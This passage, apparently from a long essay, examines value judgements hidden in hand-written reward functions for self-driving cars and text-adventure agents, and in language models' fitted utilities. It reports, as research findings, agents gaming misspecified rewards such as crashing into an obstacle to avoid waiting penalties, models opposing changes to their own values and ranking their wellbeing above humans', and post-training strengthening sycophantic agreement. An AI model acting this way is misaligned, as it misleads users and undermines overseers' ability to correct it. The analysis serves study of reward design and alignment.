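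The readout changed throughout this training, while the labelled examples stayed fixed. This resembles Hibbard's idea of matching a specification to a changing model, with the examples as the specification. The result supports having people keep a fixed standard outside the network, but it doesn't support using a fixed readout inside it.

The standard was also incomplete because the examples showed the models what to avoid but not what a good response looks like. At most 1 per cent of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were garbled. The paper leaves open whether refitting would work under stronger optimization.

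Another option is to freeze the network that the probe reads. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write useful practice tasks, and its probe reads each task through a frozen reference model. The model in training can't raise its reward by shifting those activations. It can still write tasks that the probe overrates, so the paper also tries combining several probes. For the courier, freezing would mean scoring every plan with the old world model. The score for "delivered" would stay attached to the same thing, but the robot would never take the doorstep into account.

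Rewards based on internal readouts can also leave much of a problem unsolved. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to train a language model to correct its own hallucinations. Its pipeline fixed 22 per cent of them, correctly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the other 42 per cent.

### Results that would favour each view

None of these experiments tests what happens when a model splits one category into two, because the labels had the same two categories before and after training. A direct test would give an agent a score for one category, let it learn to divide that category, and compare the agent's choices with what people want once they know about the distinction.

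The fixed-scoring view would gain support if descriptions written before the split led the agent to the choices people wanted, even when a planner searched hard for exceptions. Value learning would gain support if the agent did well only after asking people about the new distinction. Active inference would gain support if the agent kept seeking the right outcomes without anyone rewriting its preferences over hidden states.

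The facts-only view needs a different test, since its predictor doesn't choose anything. Researchers could train several predictors separately, give them the same sentence for H, and ask about cases that nobody had considered when writing the sentence. Close agreement would suggest that the sentence has a stable meaning, though the predictors could all share the same mistake. If they disagreed because they had learned different categories, and more data didn't reduce the disagreement, that would support the view that a world model can't be free of values.

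## What judgements do hand-written scores contain?

Hand-written scores contain many value judgements, and readers can work some of them out from the numbers. The courier robot's exchange rate between injuries and minutes is an implied trade-off, because it follows from the scores even if nobody intended it.

Researchers have published enough real scores that we don't have to rely on the example of an imaginary courier. Some wrote rewards for self-driving cars, and others attached moral labels to events in text adventure games.

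### Eight checks on driving rewards

Driving researchers use the term "reward function" for a scoring function that produces a reward at each step. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 papers. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars that they had found at a top robotics or machine-learning venue when they began, plus some from respected driving-focused venues. They picked 10 arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out.

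They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a style of driving instead of its results, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Order | Scoring a crash above staying parked | 7 of 9 |
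| 3. Risk | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Rewarding bad behaviour that agents then learn | One mild case |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Leaving out something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundancy | Counting one outcome twice | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Adjusting the scores until the agent behaves | 8 of the 8 whose researchers described their process |
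| 8. Incomplete description | Not publishing the full reward function and settings | 9 of 10 |

Shaping gives a learner more frequent feedback by rewarding habits that usually help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. But it can change which behaviour scores best. One paper penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. Some shaping methods provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

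The fifth check is the most subjective. Knox and colleagues looked for eight things, including fuel use, wear on the car, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They acknowledge that readers could disagree about whether a reward function covers them.

### From scores to an acceptable crash rate

The risk check applies the expected-utility rule to three outcomes. Suppose a completed trip scores s, a trip that ends in a crash scores c, and staying parked scores i. If the car completes the trip with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving beats parking when

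p × s + (1 − p) × c > i

Solving for p gives

p > (i − c) / (s − c)

If a completed trip scores 10, a crash −100 and parking 0, the right-hand side is 100/110, or about 0.91, which means ten completed trips for every crash. If trips are 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, driving and parking have the same average score when the car crashes once every 10.5 km. Under these scores, a car that did slightly better than that should drive rather than park, though nobody would let it onto a road.

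Knox and colleagues could estimate all three scores for nine of the ten reward functions. Only two of the nine scored a crash below staying parked.

Cai and colleagues used the stricter of the two scores to train a car to drive through crowds. The car loses 0.1 for every tenth of a second, 0.1 whenever it accelerates or brakes, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle at v metres per second. A completed 40-metre trip scores −31.42, staying parked for the full two minutes scores −120, and a crash halfway scores about −2,342. (The paper gives −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term, but its later figures match −2,342.) With these scores, driving is better on average than staying parked only if the chance of completing the trip is above 0.9617, or about 25 completed trips per crash.

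The other reward function is for a turn at a junction. Isele and colleagues gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. With these values, it takes more than ten completed turns to offset one crash.

Knox and colleagues compare these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. At Cai and colleagues' break-even point, a car would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate that assumes alcohol makes a crash 37 times as likely. The human figures in the table follow from these two ratios.

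| Standard | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Break-even point, Isele and colleagues' rewards | 0.11 |
| Break-even point, Cai and colleagues' rewards | 1.02 |
| Drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 | about 2,000 |
| US drivers aged 16 or 17 in general | about 75,000 |

Police reports miss many minor bumps, so the real gap is smaller, but hardly by a factor of 2,000.

Even a time limit can contain a value judgement. In Cai and colleagues' simulation, a parked car loses 1 point per second until the time runs out. If the limit were 60 seconds instead of 120, parking would score −60 and the break-even point would rise to about 3.2 km per crash. The safety standard would be three times as strict with the same crash penalty. This calculation treats the limit as the end of the trip, as Knox and colleagues do, but in the original training the limit only stopped the simulation.

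### When a crash scores better than parking

For the other seven reward functions, the formula gives a negative number, so driving scores better than parking even if the car is certain to crash halfway. Six of the seven are for ordinary driving, and one is for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.

You can see how this happens in the individual scores. The last column of the table below follows from the scores Knox and colleagues list for three of the papers.

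| Reward function | Reward for driving | Penalty | The penalty equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, for a roundabout | 5 per tenth of a second at the best speed | 10 for any collision | 0.2 seconds of driving |
| Liang and colleagues, for city streets | 60 per tenth of a second at 60 km/h | 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.17 seconds of driving |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for the CARLA driving simulator | 1 per metre | 0.00002 for total damage to the car | 0.02 millimetres of progress |

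A crash reduces the car's total reward by more than this table suggests, because it also ends the trip and the car earns nothing further. With Chen and colleagues' rewards, a crash halfway through the trip loses the car 623.5 in total, nearly all of it future reward. The same crash one second before the destination loses it only about 60. The implied penalty for hitting somebody therefore falls by about 90 per cent between those two points, though surely none of the designers thinks that hitting somebody matters less near the end of a trip.

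The same arithmetic can make a car crash deliberately. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) recounts an example from the 2023 survey in which an obstacle blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but a car that loses points for every second without progress may score better by driving into the obstacle, because a long enough wait loses more points than a collision.

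### Scores tuned by trial and error

All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms until the car learned to drive well enough. In a separate survey of 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92 per cent had also designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

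They also watched 30 experts, who each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent counts as fed only if it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The experts chose four scores, one for each combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not thirsty.

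A score of 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry would have worked with any of the available learning algorithms, but 97 per cent of the experts added shaping. The right behaviour scored best under 83 per cent of the submitted reward functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that experts ranked how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The ranking is sensible, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step. If the food is 9 steps away, walking there earns about 0.3 a step, eating for 10 steps until thirst returns earns 1 a step, and walking back loses about 1 a step. The round trip earns roughly 3.7 over 28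 steps, or 0.13 a step, so the agent does better by staying at the water and never eating. While they worked, 83 per cent of the experts reasoned by ranking situations, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Designing a reward function by trial and error can also make it suit only one learner. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with the same algorithm at two discount factors, which set how much weight an agent gives later rewards. For each discount factor, they ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Experts had the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

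The trained car will act on a weight tuned in this way, but the weight partly reflects how one algorithm learns. An auditor who reads it as the designer's opinion of crashes may therefore attribute to her a view she never held.

Researchers have begun to automate the search for good reward functions. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes reward functions for a racing game from text instructions. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, then evaluates the resulting driving, and people give feedback. The system produced agents competitive with a champion-level racing program. It spares engineers much of the tuning, but part of the judgement about what counts as good driving now comes from the vision-language model.

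### Driving rewards since the survey

Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the reward functions they reviewed just added up their terms, and that many gave every collision the same penalty. A scrape at walking pace then counted as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Many of the functions left out comfort, and none included fuel costs or adjusted to the driving context.

The review discusses two ways to avoid weights. One is a lexicographic ordering, in which the designer ranks the objectives strictly, and a less important one matters only once the car has done well enough on those above it. The designer still has to trade safety against speed, because any movement adds some risk and a car that always put safety first would never move. The designer therefore sets a threshold for "safe enough", which determines how much risk the car may take to arrive.

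The second option is a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. The car looks for the plan that breaks the fewest important rules. Engineers don't have to write weights or thresholds and can learn some of the priorities from data, but someone still has to decide which rules to include and whose driving to learn from.

Weighted sums were still typical in 2025, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). That survey also warns against treating the possible terms as a checklist, because extra terms can conflict and obscure the main task. This advice is in tension with the fifth check, since an outcome without a term isn't counted in the car's score. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that earlier safety terms were too simple and that designers need better ways to set priorities among conflicting objectives. Another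 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, lists terms in use, including a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also collect.

A better world model doesn't remove these problems. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a learned world model with a hand-written reward. The car gains points for distance along the lane and for speed, loses points for straying from the lane's centre, and receives a final bonus or penalty. Distance per step and speed are nearly the same quantity, so the reward counts fast driving twice. The penalty for straying from the lane's centre is a shaping term. A single crash penalty covers every kind of collision. The same checks apply to costs, so LeCun's hand-written cost module would need them too.

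### Moral labels in text adventures

Driving rewards rarely include explicit moral judgements, whereas the scores in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) cover only morality. The researchers labelled actions in 25 text adventures that the company Infocom had published in the 1980s. In these games, a player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles, often regardless of who gets hurt. The researchers labelled 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points in human experts' walkthroughs as immoral.

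To create the labels, students learned the language Infocom used to write the games. They spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code and marking the lines where something morally significant happens. Each label has three parts: whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. If the player tries to do something and fails, the seriousness score drops by one, but never below 1.

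The students marked an event if it was significant under at least one of law, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, ordinary morality and utilitarianism. They labelled an act as bad if anything about it was bad, even if other considerations might outweigh that.

Two annotators independently labelled 42 scenes from three of the games. They always agreed on whether an event was good or bad and whom it affected, and they agreed 95 per cent of the time on how good or bad it was. Because both used the same list of examples, their agreement shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that other people would accept it.

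The researchers then gave a game-playing agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained to recognise immoral acts. Whenever the model's score for an action passed a threshold, they subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of that action's value, which effectively banned it. An "oracle" version used the students' labels instead of the model's scores.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
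|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Language-model conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Oracle, as a ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Oracle, as a penalty of 0.5 | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The language-model conscience cut immorality by 39 per cent. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent, which doesn't match its table.) The last two rows use the same labels but differ in how these affect the agent's choice. With a small penalty, an immoral act can still be worthwhile if it earns enough points. All these agents were weak players by current standards, completing less than 4 per cent of a game.

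### What the label on a theft contains

These are some of the examples that the students used for harm to others.

| Degree | Examples |
|---|---|
| 3 | Killing a person, rape, torture |
| 2 | Injury, theft, killing an animal, unwelcome kissing, huge environmental damage |
| 1 | Lying, trespassing, rudeness, frightening someone, burning money |

A theft therefore gets the label "negative, others, 2", which contains at least four judgements. The first is that theft is bad whoever owns the object and whatever the thief needs it for. The second is that theft is as bad as injuring somebody or causing huge environmental damage. The third is that it is worse than telling a lie. The fourth is that a failed attempt, which drops to degree 1, is about as bad as being rude.

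Comparing two agents requires a further judgement about how to combine the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the degrees, so two thefts score 4 and one murder scores 3. The degrees were only meant to rank acts, with murder usually worse than theft, but adding them treats murder as 1.5 times as bad as theft. They note that someone might prefer to count murder 100 times as heavily as theft.

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the idea to choose-your-own-adventure games, where a language model labels the scenes. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), it covers 134 games and labels 13 kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, deception, betrayal, stealing and spying. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) gives the scoring rule, which adds 1 for every scene with a violation of any kind.

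Suppose one agent commits a single murder and another commits two thefts, each in its own scene.

| Scoring rule | One murder | Two thefts | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket's summed degrees | 3 | 4 | The thief |
| MACHIAVELLI's count | 1 | 2 | The thief |
| Murder weighted 100 times as heavily as theft | 100 | 2 | The murderer |

Even if everyone who uses these rules agreed about what happened in the games and agreed that murder is worse than theft, they would still rank the two agents differently.

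MACHIAVELLI also measures how much power an agent gains by adding up physical power in watts, money, wellbeing and influence without weights. One unit of money counts as much as one unit of influence, so the result depends on the size of the units.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* raises a different objection, that an agent may meet situations in which betrayal is the more ethical option. An informer who betrays a murderer would get the same mark as one who betrays a friend for money. Jiminy Cricket's labels have this limitation because they deliberately leave out anything that might outweigh the harm.

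Later work has mostly used the same labels to test different agents. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the same 25 games for up to 500 steps each and again added up the degrees of harm. In the runs shown here, the models could read the games' official hint booklets. The last column divides harm by progress, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in one of their measures.

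| Model | Progress | Harm | Harm per 10 points of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 21.8 | 3.1 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 | 5.1 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 29.8% | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 23.0 | 9.7 |

Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, but the table still shows how the ranking depends on the measure. Qwen did the least harm in total, while o3 did the least relative to its progress. Choosing between the columns means deciding whether to excuse harm that a game requires. The games do require some harm, since the expert walkthroughs in the 2021 study still scored about 23 from start to finish, even though they include few unnecessary immoral acts.

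Some newer benchmarks have even simpler scores. *Survival Games* (2025), a simulation of people and language models competing for scarce food, marks each wrong, such as killing, deception or stealing, as either present or absent.

### Five kinds of judgement

The first judgement is which outcomes to include. Jiminy Cricket has labels for good deeds, but its main immorality measure adds up only harm to others. An agent that saves a life and then tells a lie therefore gets a worse score than one that does nothing.

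Hand-written scores also rank outcomes. Liang and colleagues' driving rewards deduct 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting a tree, so they treat hitting a person as worse than hitting a tree but only as bad as hitting a parked car.

The ratios are harder to justify, because the outcomes come in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting every outcome into money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a minute saved by the courier is worth 50 cents, preventing a death is worth about 44 years of saved time. The public can at least debate a figure like this, but it also depends on judgements, such as whether to base it on what people would pay for safety when some can afford to pay more than others.

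Designers also decide how scores add up. Liang and colleagues' car loses 100 points for every tenth of a second it spends in the opposite lane and 100 points once for hitting a pedestrian, so one second in the wrong lane loses as many points as hitting ten pedestrians. Adding scores can also hide differences that matter to passengers. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both services get the same score if the reward is proportional to distance covered, although the researchers would much rather use the second.

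Anything the designer leaves out of a reward function scores zero, and the designer may never have chosen that score. A reward function without a term for passengers' comfort gives a smooth ride and a frightening one the same score, unless another term distinguishes them.

### Were the scores meant as values?

Designers can reasonably defend a small crash penalty as a training aid. If trips are 1 km long and score 10, matching the crash rate of teenage drivers would take a penalty of about 750,000 per crash. With that penalty, a new learner, which drives badly, would correctly learn to stay parked and would never improve. A small penalty gets it moving, and the designer may care about crashes far more than the penalty implies.

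The papers partly support this. Only three of the eight closely studied driving papers that used shaping reported how much reward their cars earned, and most judged the trained cars by other measures. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that their labels aren't absolute moral judgements, and they strongly discourage using the labels in deployed systems.

Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can give the car a usable training signal without misstating how bad a crash is. She would write down the true penalty, start training with a smaller one and raise it as the car improves. Readers could then see which number reflected her judgement about crashes and which was there to help the car learn.

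Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, in which an agent treats even badly written scores as evidence of what the designer wanted. The expert whose agent never left the water had clearly ranked "fed and not thirsty" highest. An agent that was uncertain about the expert's aims could take that ranking as a hint to look for food, much as a value-learning courier treats people's choices as evidence about w.

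Most agents, however, simply maximise their rewards. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that when agents passed a certain level of capability, their behaviour sometimes changed abruptly and their performance on the true objective fell sharply. The same scores can therefore help train a weak agent but fail with a stronger one.

Also, the defence only moves the value judgement. If the numbers don't express what the designers wanted, the designers applied their real standard when they accepted the car's driving and stopped tuning. That standard may well have been better than the one in the reward function, but nobody wrote it down, so an auditor can't check it.

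## Do trained language models carry values nobody wrote in?

A system may have values even if nobody writes scores into it. A large language model starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then put it through post-training, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Nobody writes down what an injury or a lost minute is worth at either stage. But the finished assistant will usually answer when asked which of two outcomes it prefers, and its answers may be consistent enough to imply a set of values.

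Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argue in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that the answers are this consistent and become more so as models get larger.

### From answers to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short outcome descriptions, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't count as a preference. There were 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected which ones to ask about, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

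A statistical model then treats every utility as an average plus noise:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ(x) is the average utility of outcome x, σ²(x) is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in average utility into a probability. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should pick the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until these probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

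Utilities can be fitted to any set of answers, so the researchers also tested whether the fit was meaningful. A model that answered by tossing a coin would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed such a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted answers the researchers had left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models.

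In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. When asked a question without a list of options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Finally, the researchers trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's internal activations. As models got larger, the probes' accuracy approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the models' answers.

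### Reading an exchange rate off the curve

To find out how a model trades one good against another, Mazeika and colleagues estimated its utility for different quantities N of each good X and fitted a curve:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

Suppose the curves for saving lives in two countries are

U_Japan(N) = 0.5 ln(N) + 0.15

U_US(N) = 0.5 ln(N) − 1.00

Saving one Japanese life has a utility of 0.15. The matching number of American lives satisfies 0.5 ln(N) − 1.00 = 0.15, so ln(N) is 2.3 and N is about 10. The implied trade-off is therefore 10 American lives for one Japanese life. (The rate is constant only because the slopes are equal. If the American slope were 0.4, one Japanese life would be worth 18 American ones, but 100 would be worth about 5,600.)

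The researchers report a rate of roughly ten to one for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also found that it valued about 10 Christian lives the same as one atheist life, and that it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. According to Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which uses a similar method, the paper's results equate one Nigerian life with roughly 20 American lives.

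Larger models also had more similar utilities, were less in favour of gaining power by force, and were more opposed to large changes in their own values. The last finding recalls Hibbard's agent, which had a reason to protect its utility function, but the researchers say their results don't show that current models resist such changes.

### A choice or a piece of news?

The exchange rates come from asking the model which of two observations implies the better state of the world. They suggest that it would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person, but the question doesn't involve choosing whom to save. Someone could value the American no less and still be happier to hear that a malaria patient had recovered in Nigeria than in the United States, because an American case might be a sign of an outbreak.

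One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with the paper's released code, then changed the wording so that each option also stated who would die. The order of the groups stayed the same, but the differences between them shrank.

| Implied trade-off | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

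Wording can matter this much because the exchange rate depends exponentially on the gap between two curves. Utilities run from about −3 to 3, and with the slopes in the example above, shrinking the gap from 0.91 to 0.27 on that scale lowers the rate from 6.2 to 1.7.

Mazeika and colleagues checked their utilities across seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and in the middle of long software logs, and found high correlations. But two whole sets of utilities can stay highly correlated while a single exchange rate changes severalfold, so the checks support the rankings much better than they support an exchange rate like 10 to 1.

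The paper's first author replied that the team had meant the question to be about news, and that stating the deaths describes different states of the world. The author also argued that hypothetical preferences matter, because most people would worry about someone who claimed to hate people from a certain country, even without evidence that this person would hurt anyone.

These are fair points, but if the question is about news, the answers don't show that the model would sacrifice anyone. The author also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. An auditor trying to find GPT-4o's w would first have to specify the wording of the question and whether the model may reason. The later *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has the same ambiguity because it reuses the question, both with and without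 reasoning.

### What a forced answer hides

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" indicates indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which they found made the utilities fit better across many models.

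Averaging would also improve the fit if "A" were only a habit that appears when the model has no preference. An agent that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take the money once it rises to $3,100, whereas an agent that can't compare them might keep answering "A" over a wide range of amounts. Amounts as far apart as $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 can't distinguish these cases.

The format also prevents the model from declining to answer. Suppose a model would usually refuse to rank lives by religion, but has a slight leaning that decides its answer when it must reply "A" or "B". The data would then record the leaning but not the refusal, even though the refusal is probably a better guide to how the model would behave in use.

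*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the assumption that a model has one utility per outcome plus independent noise. Under that assumption, only noise could produce cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers found cycles that this kind of noise didn't explain, even when they compared only answers to the same prompt with the options in the same order.

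An agent with several rankings can produce such a pattern. Suppose a courier robot uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- speed, safety, cost
- safety, cost, speed
- cost, speed, safety

It will prefer speed to safety, safety to cost, and cost to speed, each two-thirds of the time. No set of averages in the formula above can reproduce this, because the average for speed would have to be higher than the one for safety, safety's higher than cost's, and cost's higher than speed's. A model could have this structure for a few outcomes and still produce very few cycles overall.

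Numerical answers have a similar problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) study models' estimates of how much a person would pay for something. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a kettle, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate that person for swapping the lamp for the kettle. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. These are attributed judgements, since they concern another person's preferences. A value-learning courier that asked a language model for the residents' w might therefore get a different figure depending on how it phrased the question.

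### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A consistent ranking might still have no effect outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices, and the very consistent rankings that resulted predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out answers.

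They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate from Chinese, as entries in a competition. The prompt included a sponsor's promise to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promise. The table shows this comparison and three others on the same tasks.

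| Prompt under test | Compared with | How often its entry won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the result for high-ranked outcomes is consistent with chance. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than no prospect. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't reveal desires of the kind that motivate animals, and that an apparently misaligned preference isn't necessarily a safety concern.

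The experiment is good evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives for effort, but a verdict can affect choices without affecting effort. A courier with w = 10,000 takes the slow route, but a promised donation to a road-safety charity gives it no reason to drive more smoothly. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

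The last row of the table shows that promised outcomes can change the quality of a model's work. The researchers chose these harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may come from that training rather than from a general ranking of outcomes. They say they didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

### What does a "good" direction represent?

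The probes find information in a model's activations that predicts its choices. But that information might be only an attributed judgement, while something else determines the choice. To test whether it works as a verdict, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the choice changes.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to its choices, and trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict those utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B. They call the direction in activation space that the probe reads the "preference vector".

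They then told Gemma to play an evil character and compared the probe's scores for harmful and harmless responses. As a control, they trained another probe on a separate network that only encodes the meaning of text. The table shows the score for harmful responses minus the score for harmless ones.

| Source of the activations | Helpful assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
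| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

When the character changed, the preference reversed with Gemma's activations but not with the text encoder, so the words of the conversation alone probably don't explain the result.

The researchers added the preference vector to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. Varying the direction and strength of this change moved the chance that Gemma picked the first task from about 1 to about 99 per cent. A random vector of the same strength had no effect. The preference vector was derived from the helpful assistant's choices, but it also controlled the choices of six other characters, moving their chance of picking the first task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average.

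These results are hard to explain if the direction represents only what most people think. Most people's opinion of harm doesn't change when a model plays an evil character, so a representation of that opinion should have kept its sign. The intervention also shows that the direction can control Gemma's choices, so it works as a verdict in that model.

But the verdict belongs to whichever character the model is playing. To predict what a character would do, the model has to represent what that character favours, which is an attributed judgement about the character. The same representation also determines what the model does, because the model's output is the character's next action. A language model playing a character therefore needs no further rule to act on those preferences, whereas a courier that predicts residents' opinions needs one before the opinions affect its route. Gilg and colleagues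 found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the characters.

An accurate probe might not pass such a test. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares probe directions, which are good for reading a concept, with the difference between average activations, a common choice for steering. Its approximate formula implies that probe directions steer only about a third to two-thirds as strongly for the same side effects, though the formula sometimes predicts too small an effect. Even in Gemma, the probe generalised best at layer 32, while the intervention worked best at layer 23.

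### Before and after post-training

If these values come from human writing, base models should already contain some of them. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models have similar utilities because their training text overlaps. But they list only chat models, so we can't separate the effects of training text and post-training using their results.

Asking base models the same questions doesn't solve this. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three base models chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set. The researchers don't interpret these answers as preferences, because base models haven't learned the answer format. When GPT-4o kept answering "A", Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference. Averaging a base model's answers over both orders of the options would make the model look indifferent to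 almost everything, and someone might wrongly conclude that post-training had created all its values.

Looking inside the models avoids this problem. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions where a user has stated an opinion. It examines attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

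The base model already has attention heads that carry the user's opinion, and it tracks that opinion as a judgement attributed to the user. Post-training gives the opinion more influence over the model's answer. The ten strongest early heads of this kind have an average effect of 0.116 on the answer in the post-trained model, compared with 0.051 in the base model. Post-training hardly changed the heads that retrieve the correct answer.

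Post-training can shift models' values in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines whether models favour cultural norms or personal preferences when the two conflict. After instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, Llama shifted strongly towards personal preferences and Qwen shifted slightly towards them, while DeepSeek and Mistral shifted towards cultural norms. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) also compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version, but warns that a comparison within one model family can't support general claims about causes.

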